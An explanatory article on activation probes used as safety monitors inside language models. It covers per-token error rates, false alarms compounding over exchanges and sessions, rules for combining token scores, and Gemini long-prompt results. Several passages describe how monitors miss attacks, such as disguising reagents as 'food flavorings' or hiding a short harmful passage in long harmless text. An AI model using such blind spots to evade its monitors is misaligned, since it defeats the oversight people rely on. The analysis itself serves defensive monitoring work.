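# Why a 99.99 percent accurate probe inside a language model can still fail too often

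## What a probe reads inside a language model and what its accuracy counts

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. It estimates whether the text passing through the model has some property, such as an intent to cause harm. Developers use probes as monitors. When a probe's score is high enough, the service can block the response or send the case to a slower and better check. People often describe a probe's quality with a single percentage, such as 99.99 percent accuracy. Whether that is good enough depends on what the percentage counts and how many classifications the probe makes in a day.

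### Tokens, activations and directions

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word in many tokenization schemes, so 1,000 tokens come to about 750 words (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*). The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then adds one of these tokens to the text, and the process repeats.

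A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. The next layer computes a new activation from that one and those of the tokens before it. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, each activation has 8,192 numbers. Because an activation depends on context as well as on the word itself, "mix" has a different activation in a question about pancake batter than in a question about nerve agents.

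Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, 8,192 numbers mark a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but it obeys the same geometry. A direction is an arrow in it. For some concepts, the activations of texts that involve the concept lie further along a particular arrow than those of other texts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes this structure as "often approximately linear for certain concepts", so a given concept may not have a clean direction of its own.

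Researchers find the direction from labelled examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons and half of them harmless. Training adjusts the direction to separate these particular examples as well as possible, so it may not quite match the concept the researchers had in mind. McKenzie and colleagues had this problem when they asked GPT-4o to write examples of high-stakes and low-stakes requests. The first samples relied too heavily on specific words, so the team generated the data in several steps and then removed samples that were easy to classify from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

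### From an activation to a verdict

A linear probe is the simplest kind. Write x for the activation, w for the direction (a list of numbers as long as x) and b for a single number that shifts the result up or down. Multiply each number in x by its partner in w, add up the products, and add b:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold and otherwise lets the text pass. Training sets w and b. Developers choose the threshold separately and can change it without changing w or b.

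Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and training had produced w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −2. The probe would then give the following results for three tokens.

| Token | Activation x | Score w·x + b | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 2.4 + 0.6 − 2 = 1.0 | alarm | alarm |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.6 − 2 = −0.6 | pass | pass |
| C | (0, 4) | 0 + 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 | alarm | pass |

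On paper, the points with a score of exactly zero form a straight line at right angles to the arrow w. Token A lies one unit beyond the line, and token B lies 0.6 short of it. Token C has the same activation and score in both columns, but it triggers an alarm only at the lower threshold. The higher threshold therefore prevents a false alarm if C comes from a harmless request, but causes the probe to miss C if the request is harmful. Raising a threshold can only remove alarms, and it removes correct alarms along with false ones.

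Many probes also pass the score through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Token A's score of 1.0 becomes 0.73. It's safer to treat this as a score than as a 73 percent chance of harm. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, had to work around probe scores that did not match real probabilities well. The sigmoid keeps the scores in the same order, so any threshold on the original scores has an equivalent threshold on the new ones.

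Some probes are nonlinear. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also tried probes that first pass each activation through a small neural network. These probes still produce a score that is compared with a threshold, and their errors are counted the same way.

### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Each verdict is either an alarm or a pass, and each case is either harmful or harmless, which leaves four possibilities.

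| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Case is harmful | hit | miss |
| Case is harmless | false alarm | correct pass |

Hits and correct passes are right, misses and false alarms are errors. All the usual rates are fractions of these four counts:

- Accuracy is hits plus correct passes, divided by all cases.
- The false-positive rate is false alarms divided by all harmless cases.
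- Recall is hits divided by all harmful cases. The miss rate is one minus recall.
- The base rate is harmful cases divided by all cases. It describes the traffic, and the monitor has no influence on it.
- Precision is hits divided by all alarms.

Suppose a monitor is tested on 1,000 cases, 100 of them harmful, so the base rate is 10 percent. It catches 90 of the harmful cases and misses 10. It also raises false alarms on 45 of the 900 harmless cases and correctly passes the other 855. Its accuracy is 94.5 percent (945 of 1,000), its recall is 90 percent, and its false-positive rate is 5 percent (45 of 900). Its precision is only about 67 percent (90 of 135 alarms), so one alarm in three is false even though the monitor flags only one harmless case in twenty. Precision falls much further when harmful cases are rarer.

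The denominators are easy to muddle. False-positive rate and recall each look at one row of the table, the harmless cases or the harmful ones, and so neither depends on how many harmful cases the tester happened to include. Accuracy mixes the two rows in proportion to their size:

accuracy = recall × base rate + (1 − false-positive rate) × (1 − base rate)

In the made-up test, the accuracy is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.945, as before. The same monitor would have a different accuracy on a different mix of cases.

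Accuracy also depends on what counts as a "case". Cunningham and colleagues use training labels that apply to whole prompts, but a probe can score every token. Per-token accuracy means something only after a convention settles whether, for example, the word "the" in a request for a nerve agent recipe is a harmful token. A simple convention is to give every token the label of its exchange, which is one user request with the model's response.

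### Where probes run and why they score every token

Google is the clearest example of a company using probes in 2026. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that now run in versions of Gemini open to users. These requests are hard to detect because a request to attack a system can look very much like a request to defend one. Two other studies report research results rather than describe a running service. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes at Anthropic against attempts to extract information about biological weapons. McKenzie and colleagues looked more generally for "high-stakes" conversations, such as people asking a chatbot for medical or investment advice.

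Probes are attractive because they are much cheaper than checking all traffic with a second language model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 percent to the cost, and Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the monitored model could double it. A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe adds 8,192 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 70 billion for the model itself.

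Estimates of how much computation a probe saves depend on the comparison. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe uses about a million times less computation than a language-model monitor, while Kramár and colleagues estimate a saving of more than 10,000 times. Cunningham and colleagues could not publish the true figure for commercial reasons, so they used 0.1 percent of the main model's computation as an illustrative figure. Even at 0.1 percent, a probe uses little enough computation to run all the time. McKenzie and colleagues propose running probes on every interaction and passing uncertain cases to a method that uses more computation.

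Scoring every token is the natural next step for a probe that is always on. The dangerous part of a long prompt may be only a few words, and Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe working on the average of all the activations did worse on long inputs because the rest of the text diluted the signal. One of their remedies was to score each token separately. Probes on a model's output could also provide scores while the model is still writing.

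Both the Google and the Anthropic teams then merge the token scores into a single score for the prompt before they apply a threshold. The simplest design, which is also the easiest to count with, skips the merging and applies the threshold to each token's score, so it gives a verdict at every token.

### A service with a trillion verdicts a day

A hypothetical service with such a probe might handle 1 billion exchanges a day, each 1,000 tokens long, with one exchange in a million being harmful. Each day it would then handle 1,000 harmful exchanges and 999,999,000 harmless ones, and the probe would give 10⁹ × 10³ = 10¹² (one trillion) verdicts, one per token.

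Now let the probe be 99.99 percent accurate per token. That is one error in 10,000, and

10¹² ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁸

or 100 million errors a day, a little under 1,200 every second. This is a raw count of wrong token verdicts. How many exchanges or users they touch depends on how the errors bunch together, since a single long answer on an awkward subject can hold hundreds of them.

The largest services passed a billion exchanges a day some time ago. Using OpenAI's own records, Chatterji and colleagues counted 2.627 billion messages a day from users of ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. The count excludes business and education customers. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion across the company's products for September 2026.

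Token counts are larger still. In July, Google's chief executive said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) that the company's model APIs, which let other software use its models, were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the figure had reached nearly 32 billion by late October. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day, or 46 times the traffic of the invented service. OpenAI has reported that its own APIs processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute when GPT-5.4 was driving their use. These figures count tokens processed, not probe verdicts, but a probe that scored all of that traffic would have at least as many chances to be wrong.

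The third assumption, that one exchange in a million is harmful, has less evidence behind it. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of real traffic, but they don't give a number. The true rate surely varies with the service and the kind of harm. One in a million is a round figure for something rare that still happens every day at this scale.

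### The monitor that never raises an alarm

Suppose the invented service replaced its probe with a rule that lets everything pass. Each day the rule would produce 999,999,000 correct passes and 1,000 misses, with no hits and no false alarms. Its accuracy per exchange would be 99.9999 percent, but it would be useless because its recall would be zero.

Counting by token doesn't change the result. If every token in a harmful exchange counts as harmful, a rule that labels everything harmless is wrong on 1,000 × 1,000 tokens, or a million out of a trillion, so its accuracy is again 99.9999 percent. A probe with 99.99 percent accuracy makes a hundred times as many errors as that rule.

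We can compare the same rule with two imaginary monitors, A and B. Each is 99.99 percent accurate per exchange, so each can make 100,000 errors a day.

| Monitor | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 99.9999% |
| A | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 99.99% |
| B | 10 | 990 | 99,010 | 99.99% |

Monitors A and B have identical accuracy, even though A catches almost every harmful exchange and B catches almost none. At a base rate of one in a million, the term in the formula above that contains recall can never exceed 0.000001, so raising recall from 0 to 100 percent adds only 0.0001 percentage points to accuracy. Almost all of a monitor's accuracy comes from how it classifies harmless exchanges.

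Accuracy measured on balanced data does not carry over to a service where almost everything is harmless. McKenzie and colleagues evaluated their probes on data in which half the cases were high-stakes, which is a sensible way to compare probes. A rule that never raises an alarm scores 50 percent on such data, so it is easy to see that the rule is worthless, but it would score close to 100 percent on the service. Kramár and colleagues measured false positives and misses separately, and set their thresholds to minimise a weighted mix of the two rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary, non-cyber requests. Cunningham and colleagues judged their probes by recall at low false-positive rates, using a variant of AUROC, a measure of how well scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones.

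## Converting a per-token error rate into errors per exchange, session and day

If a service acts on the probe's verdict for every token, a single alarm is enough to interrupt the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an account of Anthropic's safeguards against weapons-related requests, notes that one flag blocks everything the model would have written afterwards. Someone with a harmless request therefore needs the whole exchange to be free of false alarms, and a per-token rate does not measure how often that happens.

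Only a million of the hypothetical service's daily tokens are harmful, so at most a million of the probe's 100 million daily errors can be misses. The rest are false positives, which puts the probe's false-positive rate per token, p, within about 1 percent of 0.0001.

### If every token were a separate draw

Suppose first that errors at different tokens are independent, as if the probe rolled a fresh 10,000-sided die at each one. A harmless token passes with probability 1 − p, and all n tokens of a harmless text pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance R of at least one false alarm is what remains:

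R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 1,000 tokens, 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.905, which makes R 9.5 percent.

| Tokens (n) | Example | Expected false alarms (np) | Chance of at least one (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | a short question and answer | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | one exchange in the invented service | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | a session of ten such exchanges | 1 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | an agent run of a hundred such exchanges | 10 | 99.995% |

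For short texts, R is almost equal to np because two false alarms rarely occur in the same text. Longer texts more often contain several, so R grows more slowly than np and levels off towards 100 percent. R passes 50 percent at about 6,930 tokens, or about 5,200 words.

On these assumptions the service flags about 95 million harmless exchanges a day. This daily figure is a count, so it takes only multiplication (999,999,000 × 0.095). A session is flagged if it contains at least one false alarm, and the chance of that grows with the session's length. If the same traffic arrived as 100 million sessions of ten exchanges, the probe would flag about 63 million of them. If it arrived as 10 million agent runs of a hundred exchanges, only about 450 runs a day would finish without an alarm. The number of flagged units falls from 95 million to 63 million to 10 million, but the share flagged rises from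 9.5 percent to 63 percent to nearly 100 percent, which makes the service unusable.

### Errors that bunch together

Independence is a convenient assumption, and nothing in the per-token rate supports it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a study of monitors for AI agents, gives the limits that hold without it:

p ≤ R ≤ min(1, np)

The lower limit holds because every text with an alarm at its first token is a flagged text, so R is at least the chance of an alarm there. The upper limit comes from the sum of the chances of an alarm at each of the n tokens. That sum counts every flagged text at least once, so R cannot exceed it. R also cannot exceed 1, because it is a probability.

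Errors can reach either limit. If they overlap perfectly, one harmless exchange in 10,000 triggers an alarm at all 1,000 of its tokens and the rest trigger none. R is then 0.01 percent, and the service flags 100,000 harmless exchanges a day. If no exchange has more than one error, the same 100 million false alarms are spread over 100 million exchanges. The per-token rate is the same in both cases, but the second interrupts a thousand times as many exchanges.

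A simple identity covers everything in between. Let m be the average number of false alarms in a harmless exchange that has at least one. An average harmless exchange has np false alarms, and this must equal R × m, so

R = np ÷ m

| False alarms per flagged exchange (m) | Harmless exchanges flagged (R) | Flagged per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully separate) | 10% | 100 million |
| 1.05 (independent) | 9.5% | 95 million |
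| 20 | 0.5% | 5 million |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 1,000 (perfect overlap) | 0.01% | 100,000 |

At this length, then, independence is close to the worst case.

Gao states the general point as a proposition about rows, which are single scored items in a test set, and units, which are whatever an alarm interrupts. Two monitors can have the same false-positive rate and AUROC over rows and still flag very different shares of units. In Gao's example, a monitor has a 5 percent false-positive rate per row and ten chances to raise an alarm per unit. It flags 40.1 percent of harmless units if the errors are independent, and anything from 5 to 50 percent if they are not. This is standard probability, and Gao doesn't present it as new. Gao warns that "more row-level test data cannot repair a misspecified unit". More token verdicts would make the estimate of p more precise, but R also depends on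 m, which can't be estimated from a pooled list of token verdicts. The tester has to record which tokens came from the same exchange and then count exchanges.

Several groups already measure false alarms over whole sequences or responses, so their rates need no conversion from tokens to responses. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) sets a probe's threshold so that at most a chosen share of healthy responses trigger any alarm.

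Even then, someone has to choose the unit. An agent may attempt the same task several times, and if one alarm on any attempt sends the task to a human reviewer, n has to cover all the attempts. The same limits apply to sessions. If the false-positive rate is 0.05 percent per exchange, a session of 20 harmless exchanges has a 0.05 to 1 percent chance of a false alarm, depending on how alike the exchanges are.

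### Why neighbouring tokens err together

A linear probe's score depends only on the activation, so two tokens with nearly the same activation get nearly the same score. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how similar two tokens' activations are at different distances apart in a text, using five open models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. The similarity fell slowly with distance, and more slowly in deeper layers.

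To find out why, Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more readable components called features. Many features stayed active over runs of consecutive tokens, and the runs tended to be longer in deeper layers. Shuffling the tokens' positions removed most of that growth, so the growth was not due to common features alone. When they deleted one long-lasting feature from the activations, the similarity within its run fell by 3 to 13 percent. Deleting a feature that was active at the start of the run but soon stopped changed the similarity by less than 1 percent. They also cite earlier work, including *Priors in Time* (2025), which found that features tied to meaning change more slowly along a text than those tied to wording and grammar.

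A probe for harmful intent is supposed to detect meaning, so its errors should come in runs too. This is an inference, because Cagnetta and Acevedo compared whole activations, and a particular probe's direction could pick up fast-changing features instead. A probe that responds to single words would make more scattered errors.

Errors can cluster by subject even when an error on one token has no effect on the next. Suppose one exchange in a hundred concerns toxicology, and the probe wrongly flags 1 percent of the tokens in those exchanges and none elsewhere. Its per-token error rate over all traffic is still 0.0001. But it flags practically every toxicology exchange, so toxicologists can't use the service, even though R falls to about 1 percent, or 10 million exchanges a day instead of 95 million.

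Direct measurements of bunching are scarce. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It applied a detector called Kelp, which reads a model's activations and updates its score at each token, in two ways at the same threshold. Kelp wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of safe responses from the open model Qwen3-8B when only the final token's score counted, and 7.5 percent when a high score at any token was enough. For Llama-3.1-8B the rates were 3.0 and 8.4 percent.

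The Qwen responses averaged about 725 tokens. If errors were independent and occurred at the final token's rate of 2.6 percent, Kelp would have flagged essentially all of the responses. To flag only 7.5 percent of them with independent errors, the per-token rate would have to be about 0.011 percent, some 240 times lower. Clustering of errors explains only part of that gap. Kelp was trained to label the first ten tokens of every response safe and to give the last ten the response's true label, so the final token is not typical. Kelp also carries information from one token to the next, which makes its scores more correlated than those of a plain linear probe.

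Response length still matters when errors cluster. Garg and colleagues sorted safe responses into five groups by length. On one of their two test sets, most false alarms from both Kelp and their own detector were in the longest fifth. The pattern was less regular on the other test set.

Checking a response repeatedly can also produce many false positives. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models, which are separate language models that classify text, on responses that grew one sentence at a time. It counted a safe response as a false positive if the guard flagged it at any stage. On a test set whose responses include the model's reasoning as well as its answer, the guard Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen flagged 45.39 percent of safe responses at some stage. When Qwen3Guard judged each finished response once, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95.3 percent on the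 same test set. Some of the false positives probably occurred because the guard was designed for finished responses but was used on fragments.

### Working back from an acceptable exchange rate

An operator usually starts from the other end, with a tolerable share of interrupted exchanges. Solving the independence formula for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n) ≈ R ÷ n when R is small

*Constitutional Classifiers++* offers a realistic target. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's system had a refusal rate of 0.05 percent. In the invented service that would mean 500,000 exchanges a day. For exchanges of 1,000 tokens, a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent requires

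p ≈ 0.0005 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0000005

or 5 false alarms in 10 million tokens, if errors are independent. The 99.99 percent probe has a rate 200 times too high. At 10,000 tokens per exchange the requirement tightens to 5 in 100 million.

If errors overlap perfectly, by contrast, the highest acceptable error rate is 0.05 percent per token, and the 99.99 percent probe's rate is a fifth of that. With 20 false alarms per flagged exchange, the limit is 0.001 percent, so the probe's error rate is ten times too high. The probe's per-token accuracy is the same in all three calculations.

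The 0.05 percent figure also describes a whole system, not the probe alone. Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, which helped make the final decision. For a probe whose alarms lead only to a second check, a 5.5 percent flag rate on 1,000-token exchanges corresponds to about 6 in 100,000 per token if flags on different tokens are independent, which is within a factor of two of the invented probe's rate. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, in which case the system's true false-positive rate was below 0.05 percent.

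### Length affects misses differently

A monitor misses a harmful exchange only if it fails at every token where the harm is visible. Let k be the number of such tokens and q the probe's chance of flagging each one. If the probe's results are independent across tokens, the chance of a miss is (1 − q)ᵏ, so even a probe that flags only 10 percent of these tokens will catch most exchanges in which the harm is visible at many tokens.

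| Tokens where the harm is visible (k) | Chance of missing all of them, with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

Step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent might run to hundreds of tokens, giving the probe hundreds of chances to detect them. But an AI agent might approve a fraudulent transfer with the single token "yes". If the activations reveal the problem only at that token, the probe has one chance to detect it, however long the exchange is.

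The false-alarm rate depends on the full length n, while the miss rate depends on k, the number of harmful tokens. Lengthening a harmful passage increases both n and k, so the false-alarm rate rises and the miss rate falls. If someone hides a 50-token harmful passage in 10,000 tokens of harmless text, k stays at 50, so the weak probe is no more likely to catch the passage. Harmless exchanges of the same length, however, trigger a false alarm 63.2 percent of the time if the per-token error rate p is 0.0001.

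Because errors bunch together, assuming independence overestimates how many harmless exchanges have a false alarm and underestimates the chance of a miss. A probe that fails at one harmful token will tend to fail at the next. In the extreme case, the verdict is the same at all k tokens, and the chance of a miss stays at 1 − q, or 90 percent for the weak probe, however long the passage is. Attackers can cause such runs of failures on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". A disguise like that can make a whole answer look harmless.

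Long texts can also make a monitor's recall look better than it is. A device that flagged tokens at random with probability 0.0001 would raise at least one alarm in 63.2 percent of 10,000-token harmful exchanges. De Negri and colleagues use random alarms as a baseline, with the same false-alarm budget as their probes. The probes are meant to detect responses that fall into endless repetition, and the study measures how often the first alarm comes before the repetition starts. The probes clearly beat random alarms on two of three models. None of the six simpler methods did much better than chance on any of the three.

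### When the compounding figure is too high

The formula gives too high a figure when false alarms cluster in particular passages or subjects, and the evidence from activations and from Kelp suggests that they often do. It is also wrong for a monitor that merges its token scores into one score per exchange before applying a threshold, as the Google and Anthropic probes in the earlier studies did. Such a monitor flags or clears each exchange once, so its error rate compounds over the exchanges in a session, not over tokens.

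The formula describes isolated spikes well. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a single token with "a spuriously high activation" could flag an entire sequence, whereas they expect harmful content to show consistent evidence across tokens, so they trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens.

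## Combining token scores into one decision

Developers have tried several ways to combine token scores into a single decision, including averaging each token's score with its neighbours' scores. A good rule should pass a harmless text in which one word, such as "anthrax", scores high, but flag a long text that is harmless except for a few dangerous sentences. These aims conflict because a rule that reduces the effect of one word can also reduce the effect of a few sentences.

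### Six rules on the same scores

Here are the sigmoid scores of two invented texts, each 12 tokens long.

| Text | Token scores |
|---|---|
| Harmless, with one spike | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Harmful, with a four-token passage | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

Write s₁ to sₙ for the token scores and S for the combined score, which the monitor compares with its threshold. The maximum rule uses the highest token score:

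S = max(s₁, …, sₙ)

This rule raises an alarm whenever any token crosses the threshold, which is the case the compounding formula describes. The harmless spike text scores 0.9 and the harmful text scores 0.7, so any threshold that catches the harmful text also flags the harmless one.

The mean counts every token equally:

S = (s₁ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

Now the harmful text scores higher, 0.30 against 0.17. But if both texts continue for another 988 harmless tokens, each scoring 0.1, the means fall to 0.102 and 0.101.

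A rolling mean averages a few neighbouring tokens at a time, and the monitor uses the highest of these averages. With a window of four tokens,

rₜ = (sₜ₋₃ + sₜ₋₂ + sₜ₋₁ + sₜ) ÷ 4, and S = max rₜ

The spike is in a window with three ordinary tokens, so it contributes only 0.30. The harmful passage fills a whole window, so its score stays at 0.70.

An exponential moving average has no fixed window. Older tokens count for less and less:

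eₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) eₜ₋₁, with e₀ = 0, and S = max eₜ

Cunningham and colleagues used this rule with α = 0.5 on a probe they trained on averaged activations. The rule gives the spike text 0.50 and the harmful text 0.66. If every other token in a text scores 0.1, a single token can't push this average above 0.55.

An attention-weighted average uses a second learned direction, q, to set how much each token counts. With xₜ for the activation at token t,

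aₜ = exp(q·xₜ), and S = (a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ) ÷ (a₁ + … + aₙ)

If the high-scoring tokens in both texts have a weight of 9 and all others a weight of 1, the spike text scores 0.46 and the harmful text 0.59.

Finally, a recurrent probe keeps a running state, a short list of numbers that it updates at every token. A common form is

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ cₜ

where cₜ is the new information from token t, and the gate gₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state it replaces. With a constant gate and cₜ equal to the token's score, this would be the exponential moving average again. A recurrent probe instead computes both from the activation, so it can learn to keep a trace of a suspicious request through pages of ordinary text. For the example, let the state be a single number, cₜ the token's score, and the gate 0.4 at the high-scoring tokens and 0.02 elsewhere. The state peaks at 0.36 in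 the spike text and 0.61 in the harmful one. At the last token of the harmful text it is still 0.57, while the exponential moving average has dropped to 0.14.

| Rule | Spike, 12 tokens | Passage, 12 tokens | Spike, 1,000 tokens | Passage, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| Rolling mean, then maximum | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
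| Exponential moving average, then maximum | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Recurrent state, then maximum | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

A monitor usually has one threshold for texts of every length. With the mean, the short harmless text scores 0.17 and the long harmful one scores 0.102, so any threshold low enough to flag the harmful text also flags the harmless one. Attention weighting has the same problem, with scores of 0.46 and 0.12. The weights would have to be far more uneven to prevent this. For a 50-token passage to make up half the total weight in a 900,000-token prompt, each of its tokens would need about 18,000 times the weight of a token outside it.

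Windows work poorly when the harmful passage is shorter than the window. With a 16-token window, the length used in Anthropic's probe, the four-token passage in the long text would score only 0.25, and the spike would score 0.15. If the harm is a single token, such as the "yes" that approves a fraudulent transfer, its row of scores can be identical to the spike's, in which case no rule based only on the scores could tell the two apart.

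### Smoothing, runs of errors and training

Another way to suppress spikes is to require several flagged tokens in a row, which De Negri and colleagues also examine. Suppose the invented service requires two. If errors were independent, each of the 999 neighbouring pairs in a 1,000-token exchange would have a 0.0001², or one in 100 million, chance of both tokens being wrongly flagged. The service would then flag about 10,000 harmless exchanges a day instead of 95 million. But if the errors come in unbroken runs of 20, requiring two in a row removes none of them, and the service still flags 5 million harmless exchanges a day.

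Some false alarms come from spikes. He, Sel and colleagues found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) that probes often reacted to a few sensitive terms in legitimate expert discussions of biology and chemistry. They started from the 16-token rolling mean and changed the training, scoring each exchange by the average of its eight highest window scores and adding a penalty for uneven window scores in harmless exchanges. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, recall was 35.55 percent higher than for strong earlier probes that also score text as it arrives.

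Averaging eight windows probably can't explain all of that gain. Successive windows overlap, so a single spike falls inside 16 of them, and all eight averaged windows could contain the same spike. The penalty acts on the spike more directly. He and colleagues applied it only to harmless exchanges, because applying it to harmful ones suppressed real evidence and made detection worse.

On shorter texts, averaging the scores of all the tokens can work better. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from the mean, from attention weighting, and from a "softmax" average, which gives higher-scoring tokens more weight. Rules based on a maximum mostly did worse, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. The examples in these data sets averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the biology and chemistry exchanges.

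A rule for combining token scores can also fail because the probe was trained under a different rule. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that when directions fitted to the activation at a text's last token were applied to every token and the maximum score was used, AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. This result applies to mismatched training, and a direction fitted to all the tokens might have done better.

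### Gemini probes on prompts of 900,000 tokens

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, far longer than the texts in those comparisons. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 1,928 cyberattack requests, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks that developed over several turns. Almost all of these 3,175 prompts were short. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation prompts.

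For the long harmless prompts, the team took coding requests from user traffic, asked Gemini to recall open-source projects on related subjects, and placed those projects' code before or after the request. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For long attacks, the team put a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last project.

Each threshold was set using a weighted mix of validation errors. False positives on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 5, so one extra percentage point of false positives counted as much as ten extra points of misses. Except for one probe trained on long prompts for comparison, the probes were trained and their thresholds chosen without any long prompts. The long-prompt results therefore show what happens when a threshold chosen on short text is applied to text of up to a million tokens.

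| Probe | False positives, short | False positives, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Maximum, 10 heads | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
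| Attention within rolling windows (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

The mean and the maximum fail in opposite ways, as in the toy example. The mean-pooled linear probe flagged only 0.5 percent of long harmless prompts but missed 99.13 percent of long attacks. The 20-head maximum probe, which takes the highest token score for each of 20 learned directions (heads) and adds them up, caught every long attack but flagged 82.14 percent of long harmless prompts. The text of the Gemini study describes attention weighting as prone to false alarms on long prompts, but its results show misses instead.

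The team selected a probe that computes attention-weighted averages inside windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest average. Text outside a window can't dilute that window's score, but a spike in one token's score is still diluted by its neighbours' scores unless the attention weights strongly favour it.

The compounding formula gives the number of independent short prompts that would produce the same false-positive rate as one long prompt. That number is about 153 for the 20-head maximum probe, about 27 for the 10-head version, 14 for the exponential moving average, and less than 2 for the selected probe. So the selected probe's false-positive rate hardly grew with prompt length. The comparison is rough, because the added text was all program code and may have been easier or harder to classify than the short prompts. The gap between the 10-head and 20-head probes may also be partly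 due to chance, since results for maximum probes varied widely between random starting points.

Even with a stricter threshold, the 20-head probe flags many harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, which favours stricter thresholds, but raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. With the weight of 1, the 20-head probe still flagged 23.40 percent of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe flagged only 0.37 percent but missed 9.96 percent of the long attacks, compared with 3.03 percent under the final weights.

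Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained this way did slightly better on long prompts than the selected probe, which had learned from short ones. But training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts, because the activations didn't fit in the training chips' memory and the team had to keep moving data in and out.

Besides its difficulty with length, the selected probe missed 26.25 percent of attacks that developed over several turns and 42.46 percent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. It also flagged 6.71 percent of short, legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. It flagged only 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts, but at that rate it would flag 7 million exchanges a day in the invented service.

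### Setting the threshold on whole sessions

Developers can avoid relying on short prompts by calibrating on the unit that an alarm interrupts. For sessions, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect harmless sessions that played no part in training.
2. Run the monitor through each one and record the highest score it reaches.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the share of sessions with any alarm stays within the budget.

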